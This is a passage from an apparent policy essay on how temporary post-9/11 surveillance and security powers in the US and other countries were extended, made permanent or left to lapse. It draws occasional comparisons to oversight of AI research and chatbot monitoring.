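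Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around the time the programme ended. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists were probably more likely to respond, so the true shares may be lower. Ruixue Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The difference was larger when Jia and colleagues took the papers' impact into account.

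The China Initiative had no sunset clause, but it ended after little more than three years because prosecutors lost cases and universities, scientists and civil rights groups objected. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to revive something like it, but the bill did not become law. The nuclear and pathogen rules lasted partly because they worked better and applied to a recognizable set of materials. AI research has no such boundary. Someone may need only a laptop to write down an idea for a more efficient training algorithm, so vetting would have to follow people and ideas.

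### Does being watched change what people read and say?

The best-known evidence of a chilling effect comes from Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, which suddenly made millions of people aware of existing surveillance. Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, over 32 months. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent after the disclosures, depending on how he measured the change, and the trend turned downwards. Other groups of articles showed no similar drop. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so this is strong evidence that awareness of surveillance deters people from lawful activity. The evidence is limited by the fact that interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news.

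Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google. They asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble, then tracked search volume in 11 countries. After the disclosures, searches fell by a few percent for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Sören Preibusch studied privacy-related behaviour online and found that interest in privacy rose, but soon faded. The drop on Wikipedia may therefore be larger than is typical.

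Experiments can separate the effects of surveillance from those of the news, but they measure less natural behaviour. Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes, after reminding some of them that the government might be monitoring them. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they believed most others disagreed with them, mainly among those who thought the surveillance was justified. She measured what people said they would do, so the result is only suggestive.

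None of these studies tested the monitoring of AI chats. People tell chatbots things they would never type into an encyclopedia, so they may have more to hold back. But many keep using chatbots even though they know that companies store their conversations. The effect of monitoring probably also depends on what people fear will happen to them. Wikipedia readers numbered in the millions and each faced little risk, while scientists of Chinese descent had seen colleagues arrested. A clearance rule for a few thousand AI researchers could therefore change behaviour more than a classifier that silently scans everyone's messages.

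## What happened to the American surveillance powers that were meant to expire after 9/11?

Most of them became permanent. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions expiry dates. In 2006, it made 14 of them permanent. The other two expired in 2020, after nine extensions. Section 702, a later and much larger power, grew out of a secret programme begun in October 2001. It expired in June 2026, but the government is still using it.

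### The first deadline

The Patriot Act had more than 150 sections, and most never had an expiry date. One of the permanent sections lets investigators search a home and tell the owner later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that only 51 of 11,129 requests to delay notice in fiscal year 2013 concerned terrorism, while most concerned drugs. Congress passed the section as part of a counterterrorism law, but its text always covered any federal crime, so this is function creep only in a loose sense.

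The 16 temporary provisions were due to expire on December 31, 2005. That month a group of senators blocked a renewal because they wanted stronger safeguards. On the day of the vote, The New York Times revealed that the NSA had been wiretapping some Americans' international calls without warrants, which strengthened the opposition. Congress passed two extensions of about five weeks each and reached a deal in March 2006.

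The 14 provisions that became permanent vary in importance. One lets investigators use foreign intelligence wiretaps, which have looser rules than criminal ones, even when gathering intelligence is not their main purpose. Another is a safeguard that lets people sue the government for misusing their information.

The two that stayed temporary were roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect who keeps changing phones, and section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records. A 2004 power to monitor a foreign "lone wolf" with no known link to a terrorist group was put on the same expiry schedule. The government later acknowledged that it had never used the lone wolf power.

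In return for renewal, critics won audits by the Justice Department's inspector general and a right for companies to challenge section 215 orders in court. In 2007 the inspector general reported that the FBI had widely misused national security letters, which it can use to demand records without a judge's approval. The letters had no expiry date, but the deadline on other powers had given Congress a chance to have the letters audited.

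### The secret reading of section 215

Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to order the handover of "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. Public debate was mostly about whether agents would use it to see what Americans borrowed from libraries.

In May 2006 the court used it far more broadly, ordering telephone companies to give the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls, every day. The records showed which numbers were connected, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA had been collecting such records since October 2001 on the president's authority alone.

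The legal argument depended on the word "relevant." The government argued that records of terrorists' calls were somewhere in the full set, and that analysts could find them only by searching all of it, so the whole set was relevant. By that reasoning, almost any large collection of data is relevant to something, and the relevance requirement no longer limits what the government may take.

The court required analysts to have a reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism before they looked it up. But in 2009 Judge Reggie Walton learned that the NSA had been comparing each day's records with a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met that standard. For several months he made the agency ask the court's permission for individual searches.

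Congress extended section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011, while the public knew nothing about the programme. Members could read a classified summary, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share the 2011 version with the full House. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme but could not legally describe it, warned that when Americans found out, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." The public learned of it in June 2013, when The Guardian published one of the orders that Snowden had leaked.

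### What the phone records achieved

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, reported on the programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without them.

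In the government's best example, which was hypothetical, officials argued that the programme could have located Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, when he phoned a house in Yemen from San Diego before the attacks. The board answered that the NSA was already intercepting calls to that house, and that the main failure was agencies not sharing what they knew.

The board concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme had no adequate legal basis and should end. It also thought that collecting everyone's call records would discourage people from contacting journalists and political groups. The two dissenters thought the programme was legal. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that the programme should not be judged only on its past successes, because the records might be valuable in a future crisis. This argument is reasonable for any precaution, but it could justify keeping nearly any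 database for ever.

The programme is close to a pure case of entrenchment. The threat of terrorism remained, but the reason for collecting these particular records had never had much support, and the programme continued for years because few people were in a position to question that reason.

### A narrower programme fails too

The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could, with court approval, request the calls of a particular suspect and of everyone in contact with that person. The NSA still received more than 434 million records in 2018 while looking at 11 targets.

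In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record collected under the new system since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive and it could not separate them from the rest. After further trouble, it shut the system down early in 2019.

The oversight board reported in February 2020 that this second programme had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of them contained information the FBI did not already have. Agents looked into a person after one report and took no further action, and the other led them to open an investigation.

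Yet in August 2019, months after the shutdown, the director of national intelligence asked Congress to renew the power permanently in case it became useful later. Congress instead extended it by three months, to March 15, 2020. The House and Senate then passed different versions of a longer renewal. The Senate came within one vote of adding a warrant requirement for Americans' internet browsing records. President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and the House abandoned the renewal.

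Section 215, roving wiretaps and the lone-wolf power expired that March. A grandfathering clause with no end date let officials keep using them in investigations that had begun before the deadline, so in principle the FBI could use section 215 for as long as it kept an old case open. For new cases, the law on business records went back to its narrower 2001 form.

### How Section 702 began and what it does

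The secret programme of October 2001 collected the content of some calls and emails as well as phone records. After The New York Times exposed part of it in 2005, the administration looked for a firmer legal basis. Congress passed a six-month law, the Protect America Act, in August 2007 and replaced it in July 2008 with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was set to expire on December 31, 2012.

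The government must usually show the surveillance court probable cause for each target. Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence instead submit a certification describing their procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). If the court approves it, they can order American communications companies to help for up to a year, without a separate court order for each target. The targets must be foreigners who officials reasonably believe are abroad. A company that stores foreigners' conversations with a chatbot would probably be covered.

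The government also collects messages that Americans send to a target. The FBI and other agencies can then search the collected data for an American's name or email address without a warrant, which is the practice critics most want to change.

Congress renewed Section 702 for five years in 2012 and for almost six in January 2018, with few changes. Its use grew within the same legal limits. Officials counted about 89,000 targets in 2013, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 349,823 for 2025, nearly four times as many.

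The purposes of Section 702 grew as well. In 2024 Congress let agencies use it to investigate the international drug trade, and according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the court approved a certification for this in April 2025 after first refusing one. Officials may also search the data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. Congress passed both changes, so this function creep was more open than the secret interpretation of Section 215.

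### Misuse and value

Much of the documented misuse concerns the FBI's searches for Americans. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 70,000 searches in March 2017 connected with security reviews of people who needed access to FBI buildings. It also reports more than 278,000 searches that broke the bureau's standards, over a period that included a peak in compliance problems in late 2020 and early 2021. According to court papers released in 2023, agents had looked up people arrested at protests over the killing of George Floyd, people suspected of storming the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

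The FBI tightened its rules, and in 2024 Congress wrote many of them into law. The bureau's own count of searches for Americans fell by 94 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but that count appears to be incomplete. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, cites press accounts of a classified court opinion from March 2026, according to which the FBI had been using a filtering tool to search the data without following the 2024 rules. The NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools. According to The American Prospect (2026), the court told the agencies to re-engineer the tools.

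Wyden (2026) wrote to other senators in June that the opinion described "serious abuses," and that searches in a category including politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025. He could not give the details of the opinion. Significant opinions are supposed to become public within 180 days, but this one was still secret in early December, almost nine months after the court issued it. Congress is therefore debating a renewal without the public knowing how the law has worked, as it did with section 215.

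There is much better evidence that Section 702 is useful than there ever was for the phone records. The oversight board examined it in July 2014, six months after its harsh report on Section 215. It counted about 30 cases in which Section 702 had led officials to terrorists or plots they had not known about. One was Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009, which the NSA came across while monitoring an email address used by al-Qaeda in Pakistan.

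The same board members applied the same test to both programmes and reached opposite conclusions, which is a good reason to believe them. The board has had trouble doing such work since January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

More recently, the government has claimed that over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That shows how heavily officials use it, but they could use it just as heavily even if they needed a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. Wyden writes that he has never heard a convincing security argument against a warrant rule with an exception for emergencies. Officials have long replied that they often need to search before they have the evidence a warrant requires, for example when they want to warn the victim of a foreign hacker.

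Courts also disagree about whether such searches need a warrant or a recognized exception. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in 2024 supported the idea that they do. The surveillance court has rejected it.

Section 702 is a less clear case of entrenchment than the phone records programme, because the main reason for it remains. Foreign terrorists, spies and hackers are still active. But its supporters now justify it at least as much by espionage, hacking and drugs as by al-Qaeda, and if they keep adding justifications, it can outlast any one of them.

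### Why collection can outlive the law

In 2008, the question arose whether surveillance orders remain in force after the law authorizing them expires. The Protect America Act, like its successor, let officials approve surveillance for up to a year and order companies to help. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated the Constitution, and in November 2007 the government asked the surveillance court to make the company comply.

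The law expired on February 16, 2008, while the judge was considering the case. Congress had extended its original 180-day term by 15 days. But an exception in the expiry clause kept existing authorizations and orders to companies in effect "until their expiration." Yahoo accepted that its orders were still valid but argued that the court had lost the power to enforce them.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court disagreed in *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc* (2014), a 2008 ruling that officials later released. Judge Walton saw no reason why Congress would keep the orders in force but remove the means of enforcing them. Yahoo's reading would also, oddly, have spared a company that had always refused to comply, while one that had obeyed until February could still be taken to court. Yahoo had quoted members of Congress who called the law a six-month stopgap, but Walton answered that those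 members had not mentioned the exception.

Yahoo asked to wait until its appeal was over, but the court refused. Yahoo began handing over data under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*, and lost the appeal that August. In a letter to the appeal court, released years later, acting Solicitor General Garre (2014) noted that the orders would not expire until September, seven months after the law did.

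Section 702 has a similar grandfathering clause, and the Brennan Center argues in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) that Congress made it clearer after the Yahoo case. Companies that obey a valid order are protected from lawsuits even after the law expires, and those that refuse risk fines of at least $250,000 a day, so few would be likely to refuse.

The clause has one clear advantage over the older one for section 215, because it protects orders, which last a year at most, rather than investigations, which can stay open indefinitely. But the government can largely choose how long the extension lasts, because it decides when to apply for a new certification. If it obtained approval the day before the law expired, the surveillance would continue for another year.

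### The deadlines of 2026

The court approved the latest certification on March 17, 2026, about a month before Section 702 was due to expire on April 20. House Republican leaders wanted to renew the law for five years or 18 months, but some Republicans helped defeat both plans. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House agreed by voice vote to a 10-day extension, as PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026) reports, and the Senate then approved it too.

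The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026). On April 30, hours before the new deadline, both houses agreed to what the press called a 45-day extension. The bill's only purpose, according to the Congressional Record (2026), was to replace "April 30, 2026" with "June 12, 2026."

Wyden let the bill through the Senate in return for a letter from the Intelligence Committee's leaders asking the administration to publish the secret March opinion within 15 days. The expiry deadline had given him enough leverage to get the letter, but the administration refused to publish the opinion.

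In June, Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in intelligence, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was known for accusing Trump's critics of mortgage fraud, and Democratic support for renewing Section 702 collapsed. Even Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a long-standing supporter of the provision, opposed a short extension, according to Connecticut Public's *Himes, CT delegation oppose FISA over Trump's intelligence pick* (2026).

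The law expired on June 12. This was its first real lapse; Congress had also missed a deadline in April 2024, but only by hours. The law lapsed because enough members distrusted the person who would be in charge of the surveillance, not because anyone had shown that the surveillance was useless or that the threat had passed.

The surveillance did not "go dark," as supporters had warned it would, because the March certification lets the agencies continue it until March 17, 2027. The Brennan Center had made this point before the vote to persuade members that they had time to demand reforms. A grandfathering clause can therefore help reformers by making a lapse less frightening. But it also reduces the effect of a lapse, which after six months would have made no noticeable difference to most people abroad whose messages the NSA collects.

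If Congress does nothing, after March the government will need a separate court order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly do this for 350,000 people. Six days before the lapse, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's Intelligence and Judiciary committees urged the administration to draft, "if necessary," an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Depending on what it covered, such an order could leave the programme resting on the president's authority alone, as it did when it began in 2001.

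### Renewal through the defence bill

In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers had done this before. The Record's *Section 702 extension inches closer after Senate approves temporary renewal* reports that in December 2023 the Senate voted 87 to 13 for a defence bill that kept Section 702 alive until April 2024, after blocking Senator Rand Paul's attempt to separate the extension from the bill.

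Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Himes, who is likely to become chairman of the Intelligence Committee, now wants to finish the renewal before then. He argued that if Congress waits until next year, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden has never felt so close to real reform. EFF and more than 25 other groups have asked Congress not to add the renewal to the defence bill without a proper debate.

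This year's defence bill is a less reliable vehicle than usual for Section 702. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed it by only 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran. By November 18 negotiators from the two houses had not settled whether to include Section 702, and at the start of December they had still not produced a final text.

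### An emergency renewed by signature

On September 14, 2001, President Bush declared a national emergency because of the attacks and the continuing threat of more. He used it mainly to call up reservists and to suspend some limits on the size of the armed forces. The Patriot Act and Section 702 do not depend on the emergency, so ending it would not stop any of the surveillance described here.

The national emergency declared after 9/11, like Obama's cyber emergency, lapses unless the president renews it each year. Presidents of both parties have done so every September, 23 times by 2024. The National Emergencies Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but Congress has largely ignored this duty.

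The early renewals are easy to defend because American troops were fighting in Afghanistan and reservists were serving there. By 2022 the troops had left, and the case for an emergency over the 2001 attacks was much weaker. These renewals are better evidence of entrenchment than Section 702 is. They also show that a yearly deadline achieves little when the person who benefits from the power can renew it alone, with a short notice that few people read.

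### Twenty deadlines

The table lists every expiry date that Congress set for the temporary Patriot Act powers and for Section 702 and its predecessor.

| Deadline | Power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 31, 2005 | Patriot Act, 16 provisions | Extended to Feb 3, 2006 |
| Feb 3, 2006 | Same | Extended to Mar 10, 2006 |
| Mar 10, 2006 | Same | 14 made permanent; section 215 and roving wiretaps extended to Dec 31, 2009, with new safeguards |
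| Dec 31, 2009 | Section 215, roving wiretaps, lone wolf | Extended to Feb 28, 2010 |
| Feb 28, 2010 | Same | Extended to Feb 28, 2011 |
| Feb 28, 2011 | Same | Extended to May 27, 2011 |
| May 27, 2011 | Same | Extended to June 1, 2015 |
| June 1, 2015 | Same | Lapsed for a day; bulk collection banned, powers extended to Dec 15, 2019 |
| Dec 15, 2019 | Same | Extended to Mar 15, 2020 |
| Mar 15, 2020 | Same | Expired, except for older investigations |
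| Feb 1, 2008 | Protect America Act | Extended to Feb 16, 2008 |
| Feb 16, 2008 | Same | Expired; Section 702 replaced it in July |
| Dec 31, 2012 | Section 702 | Extended to Dec 31, 2017 |
| Dec 31, 2017 | Same | Extended to Jan 19, 2018 |
| Jan 19, 2018 | Same | Extended to Dec 31, 2023, with minor changes |
| Dec 31, 2023 | Same | Extended to Apr 19, 2024 |
| Apr 19, 2024 | Same | Renewed hours late to Apr 20, 2026, with limits on FBI searches but wider reach |
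| Apr 20, 2026 | Same | Extended to Apr 30, 2026 |
| Apr 30, 2026 | Same | Extended to June 12, 2026 |
| June 12, 2026 | Same | Expired; collection may continue to Mar 17, 2027 |

Congress extended the powers with little or no change at 14 of the 20 deadlines. That count exaggerates how automatic renewal was, because ten of those extensions lasted less than six months and mostly gave members time to argue. At the other ten deadlines, Congress made most of the powers permanent once, extended them largely unchanged four times, narrowed them twice and let them expire three times.

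Whether the 2024 law counts as a second narrowing is debatable. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026), it made 56 changes, and supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers since then show. The law restricted FBI searches but also made more kinds of company subject to orders. A House amendment to require warrants failed on a 212-212 tie.

Of the three expiries, only the lapse of March 2020 ended powers permanently, and by then the NSA had already abandoned the most controversial of those powers. Congress replaced the Protect America Act with Section 702 within five months of its expiry, and Section 702 is still in use.

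The record is worse if we count provisions instead of deadlines. Of the 18 temporary powers (the 16 in the Patriot Act, the lone-wolf power, and Section 702, counted together with its predecessor), 14 are now permanent, three have ended and one is in doubt. This count is only a rough measure because it gives a minor rule on sharing information the same weight as Section 702.

### What actually forced change

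The best evidence that deadlines can work comes from two Senate votes. In November 2014, more than a year after Snowden's disclosures, a bill to end the bulk collection of phone records won 58 votes, two short of the 60 it needed to proceed. The next expiry date was more than six months away, so members could safely do nothing. In June 2015, just after section 215 expired, a similar bill passed 67 to 32. Some senators who disliked the reform preferred it to losing the power altogether. A federal appeals court had also ruled in May that section 215 did not allow the bulk collection, which probably helped the bill pass.

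The four extensions between 2009 and 2011 also came with deadlines, but those deadlines changed nothing. The main difference was that the public did not yet know about the phone records. Once people knew, they had a reason to object, and the deadline gave them some power. The same thing happened with Section 702 after the 2023 court papers revealed the FBI's improper searches, though the reforms were weaker.

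Technical faults stopped the second phone records programme, not public pressure or a deadline. The law authorising it was still in force at the time, and officials were preparing to ask for a permanent one.

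## Did temporary security powers end in other countries and other crises?

Surveillance powers lasted in Germany, France and Australia much as they did in the United States. Powers to detain people were harder to keep, and governments shut down most of the best-known systems for tracking COVID-19. One American security programme ended even though almost everyone in the House of Representatives wanted to keep it.

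### Germany stops setting deadlines

Three of the September 11 pilots had lived in Hamburg, and Germany had a new counterterrorism law by January 2002. It let the intelligence services demand customer records from airlines, banks and telephone companies, and use IMSI-catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast to identify nearby phones. These powers would expire after five years unless parliament decided, after an evaluation, to keep them.

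Germany's parliament extended the temporary powers in its 2002 counterterrorism law in 2007, 2011 and 2015. The third time, the government said in the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verlängerung der Befristung von Vorschriften nach den Terrorismusbekämpfungsgesetzen* (2015) that it wanted another expiry date so that legislators would keep an eye on the powers. In 2020 the governing parties made the powers permanent. They argued in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entfristung von Vorschriften zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2020) that fighting terrorism was a permanent task, so another deadline made no sense. They also cited right-wing terrorism, which was not the reason for the 2002 law but was a real danger, as a gunman had murdered nine people in a racist attack in Hanau that February.

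The sponsors relied heavily on four favourable official evaluations. For the last one, an outside institute advised on the method, but the agencies that used the powers largely judged for themselves whether the powers worked. In the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entfristung von Vorschriften zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2020), a critic told parliament that no serious evaluation had ever taken place, because nobody had examined the combined effect of all the surveillance laws. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union complained in *Neues Anti-Terror-Gesetz schafft unkontrollierbare Befugnisse für Geheimdienste* (2020) that the vote came three days after the hearing. It also argued that parliament had originally accepted the law only because of the expiry date and the promised evaluation.

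By then few parties were in a good position to object. The Humanistische Union's *Terrorismusbekämpfungsergänzungsverlängerungsgesetz* (2012) quotes a Social Democrat who pointed out in 2011 that nearly every group in parliament shared responsibility for the powers. His party had introduced them with the Greens and extended them with the Christian Democrats, who were now extending them again with the Free Democrats.

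### France's experiment

Since 2015, French law has allowed the intelligence services to run algorithms on telecommunications companies' networks. The algorithms go through data about everyone's connections, such as who contacted whom and when, and flag patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. Officials need further authorization to identify who is behind a flagged pattern. This is quite similar to how AI companies' classifiers scan every conversation to find a few, although the French algorithms do not read messages.

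The French parliament introduced the power as an experiment that would end in 2018, then moved the date to 2020 and again to 2021. Only three algorithms were running by then, and most of the evidence about what they had found was secret. In July 2021 parliament made the power permanent and extended the algorithms to full web addresses, which can show what someone is reading. The government had defended this extension in an impact study for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. La Quadrature du Net (2021), a digital rights group, had objected to both changes. In 2024 parliament also let the intelligence services use the algorithms against foreign interference, again as an experiment, until 2028.

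The 2021 law also made permanent some powers that came from an actual state of emergency. President Hollande declared it on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, and it ended two years later. Before then, parliament had written milder versions of four emergency measures into ordinary law, on trial until the end of 2020. The Conseil national des barreaux (2021), the national bar council, lists them as security zones, closures of places of worship, restrictions on individual suspects, and home searches. The government told the Assemblée nationale that the pandemic had stopped it from presenting a permanent law in time, so parliament extended the trial by seven months. The first article of the Journal officiel's *LOI no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (2021) then repealed the paragraph containing the expiry date.

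### Australia's three-year law, 23 years on

Since 2003, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, has been able to make people answer its questions even if nobody suspects them of a crime. Refusing can mean five years in prison. The original law also let ASIO have people detained for up to a week. The government's first bill had no expiry date. Parliament added one after 15 months of debate, the second-longest in its history according to *The Extraordinary Questioning and Detention Powers of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation* (Burton, McGarrity and Williams, 2012).

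Sunset clauses were rare in Australia's federal anti-terrorism laws. Parliament had passed more than 50 of these laws by 2012, but McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, found only two that had included one. They cite the complaint that a sunset clause is the "spoonful of sugar" that helps a bad law through parliament. Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, think the only real purpose of the ASIO law's sunset clause was to get the law passed by winning the opposition's votes.

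The later record mostly supports them. The parliamentary committee that reviewed the powers in 2005 called them "extraordinary" and recommended extending them for another five years. The government chose ten, arguing that the threat remained and that frequent reviews would distract ASIO from its work. In 2014 parliament extended the powers again before the scheduled review, citing the war in Syria and Iraq. It passed short extensions in 2018 and 2019, then a rewritten law that would expire in 2025, which it later extended by 18 months.

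ASIO rarely used the powers for most of this time. The PJCIS, the committee that now reviews the intelligence agencies, counts 15 warrants in the first three years, one between 2007 and 2020, four over the next two financial years, and none in the three after that. ASIO never asked to detain anyone. Bret Walker, the official monitor of security laws, read the file on every warrant and concluded in 2012 that questioning was useful but that no real or hypothetical scenario required detention. His successor agreed in 2016, as did the committee in 2018.

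Repeated reviews helped to remove the useless detention power, but Parliament didn't abolish it until 2020, eight years after Walker's advice. The same law broadened the questioning power. It lowered the minimum age from 16 to 14, added espionage and foreign interference to the permitted subjects, and let the attorney-general issue warrants without involving an independent authority.

In 2025 the government proposed to make the questioning power permanent, and the PJCIS (2026) supported this while asking for stronger safeguards. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026) reports that the government dropped the proposal in June after public opposition. The law passed on August 20 renews the power for three more years but expands it to cover more subjects, including sabotage, communal violence and serious threats to the border. Parliament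 also kept the warrants for 14-year-olds, although ASIO had suggested in 2024 that it did not need to question minors.

### Canada votes no

Critics of Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of December 2001 worried most about two of its powers, preventive arrest and investigative hearings. Preventive arrest allowed police to hold someone without charge for up to 72 hours to prevent a terrorist act, and a judge could then impose conditions on the person for a year. In an investigative hearing, a judge could compel someone to answer questions about a terrorism offence. The powers would lapse early in 2007 unless both houses of parliament passed a resolution to extend them.

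A House of Commons subcommittee recommended an extension, with changes. But the Conservatives now led a minority government, and in February 2007 the Liberals, who had written the law, joined two smaller parties to defeat the extension by 159 votes to 124. Opponents could point out that police had never used preventive arrest, and that the one investigative hearing a judge had ordered, in the Air India bombing case, had never taken place.

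The powers came back six years later. The House of Commons passed the bill restoring them in April 2013, nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing and two days after police announced arrests in a plot against a Canadian passenger train. The bombing and the arrests made the bill harder to oppose, but they did not inspire it, because the government had introduced it more than a year earlier. In 2019 Parliament abolished investigative hearings but kept a version of preventive arrest.

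Canada is therefore the best example of a sunset clause working as its supporters hope, at least for a while. Parliament considered two powers that officials had barely used and let them expire. It did so against its reviewers' advice, whereas Australian legislators kept a power that their reviewers had advised them to drop.

### Britain replaces detention with something milder

Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, also passed in December 2001, let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if the government could not deport them, for example because they might face torture. The power would lapse unless parliament renewed it after 15 months and every year after that, and it would end for good in November 2006 in any case. Parliament renewed it in 2003 and 2004.

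To detain people this way, the government had to set aside part of the European Convention on Human Rights, which a state may do only in war or in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. In December 2004 the country's highest court, which then sat in the House of Lords, ruled by eight to one that the detention broke human rights law. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but objected that the measure was disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners, since British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. A court can therefore reject an exceptional measure without deciding whether the danger is real, which is useful when the evidence is secret.

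The ruling left the law in force, because British courts cannot strike down an act of parliament. The next renewal was due in March 2005, but ministers chose not to ask for one. Instead, parliament created control orders after a sitting that ran through the night and into the following evening. The orders let the home secretary impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors. They were less severe than prison, but they applied to British citizens too.

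Parliament also had to renew control orders every year, and it did so each time. In 2011 a new coalition government abolished them after a review. Burton and Williams's *What Future for Australia's Control Order Regime?* (2013) describes their replacement, TPIMs, as more targeted. Parliament extended TPIMs in 2016. Over ten years, Britain moved from indefinite detention to strict controls and then to milder ones, but it kept some special power throughout.

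*Do sunset clauses work* (PSA Parliaments, 2016), which outlines research on three British and two Australian laws, concludes that their sunset clauses did not enable parliament to hold the government to account. The British detention case fits this only partly. Parliament did little with its yearly votes before the ruling, but the approaching deadline probably made ministers respond to the ruling faster.

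### A safety programme that 409 members wanted

Some security measures expired despite having political support. The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, required sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to report them, assess how an attacker might use or steal them, and follow a security plan that federal inspectors could check. They covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. Congress had extended the programme four times with support from both parties before it expired, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*.

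In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme for another two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that an objection blocked the bill in the Senate on July 26, shortly before the summer recess. Rand Paul, who has also fought the renewal of Section 702, made the objection. The programme expired on July 28.

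The programme's compulsory measures all stopped at once. CISA, the agency in charge, announced in its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* that it could no longer require sites to report their chemicals, inspect the sites or enforce their security plans. It could only encourage sites to keep their protections and offer voluntary help. Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) reports that within a month, thousands of people had missed the terrorist watch list checks that the programme had required for access to the sites. Murray, who ran the programme, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no chemical security regulation for the first time in 15 years.

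Congress has not restored the programme. Other federal rules still cover accidents at chemical plants, but they were not written to stop deliberate attacks. No terrorist attack on an American chemical plant has occurred since the programme ended, but we can conclude little from this because such attacks were very rare while it existed.

The chemical programme lapsed for reasons unrelated to whether it worked. It had almost unanimous support in the House, but it had no grandfathering clause, unlike Section 702, and few senators were willing to spend scarce time on it. Congress set no expiry date for the vetting of scientists who handle dangerous pathogens, so that vetting never faced this problem. Inspections of large AI data centres would resemble the chemical programme more than the NSA's surveillance, so people who want them have reason to worry that they would end too early.

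### What became of COVID-19 tracking

The pandemic is a useful comparison because many governments built tracking systems within months of each other and called them temporary. There seems to be no complete count of what happened to these systems. The table shows some of the best-documented cases, across several kinds of system.

| Place and system | Use by police or for other purposes | What happened to it |
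|---|---|---|
| Singapore, TraceTogether | Police used it in a murder case | Closed in February 2023; data deleted, except for the murder case |
| Australia, COVIDSafe | Banned by law from May 2020 | Closed in August 2022 |
| Western Australia, SafeWA | Police used it in two investigations; banned in June 2021 | Closed after check-ins ended in 2022 |
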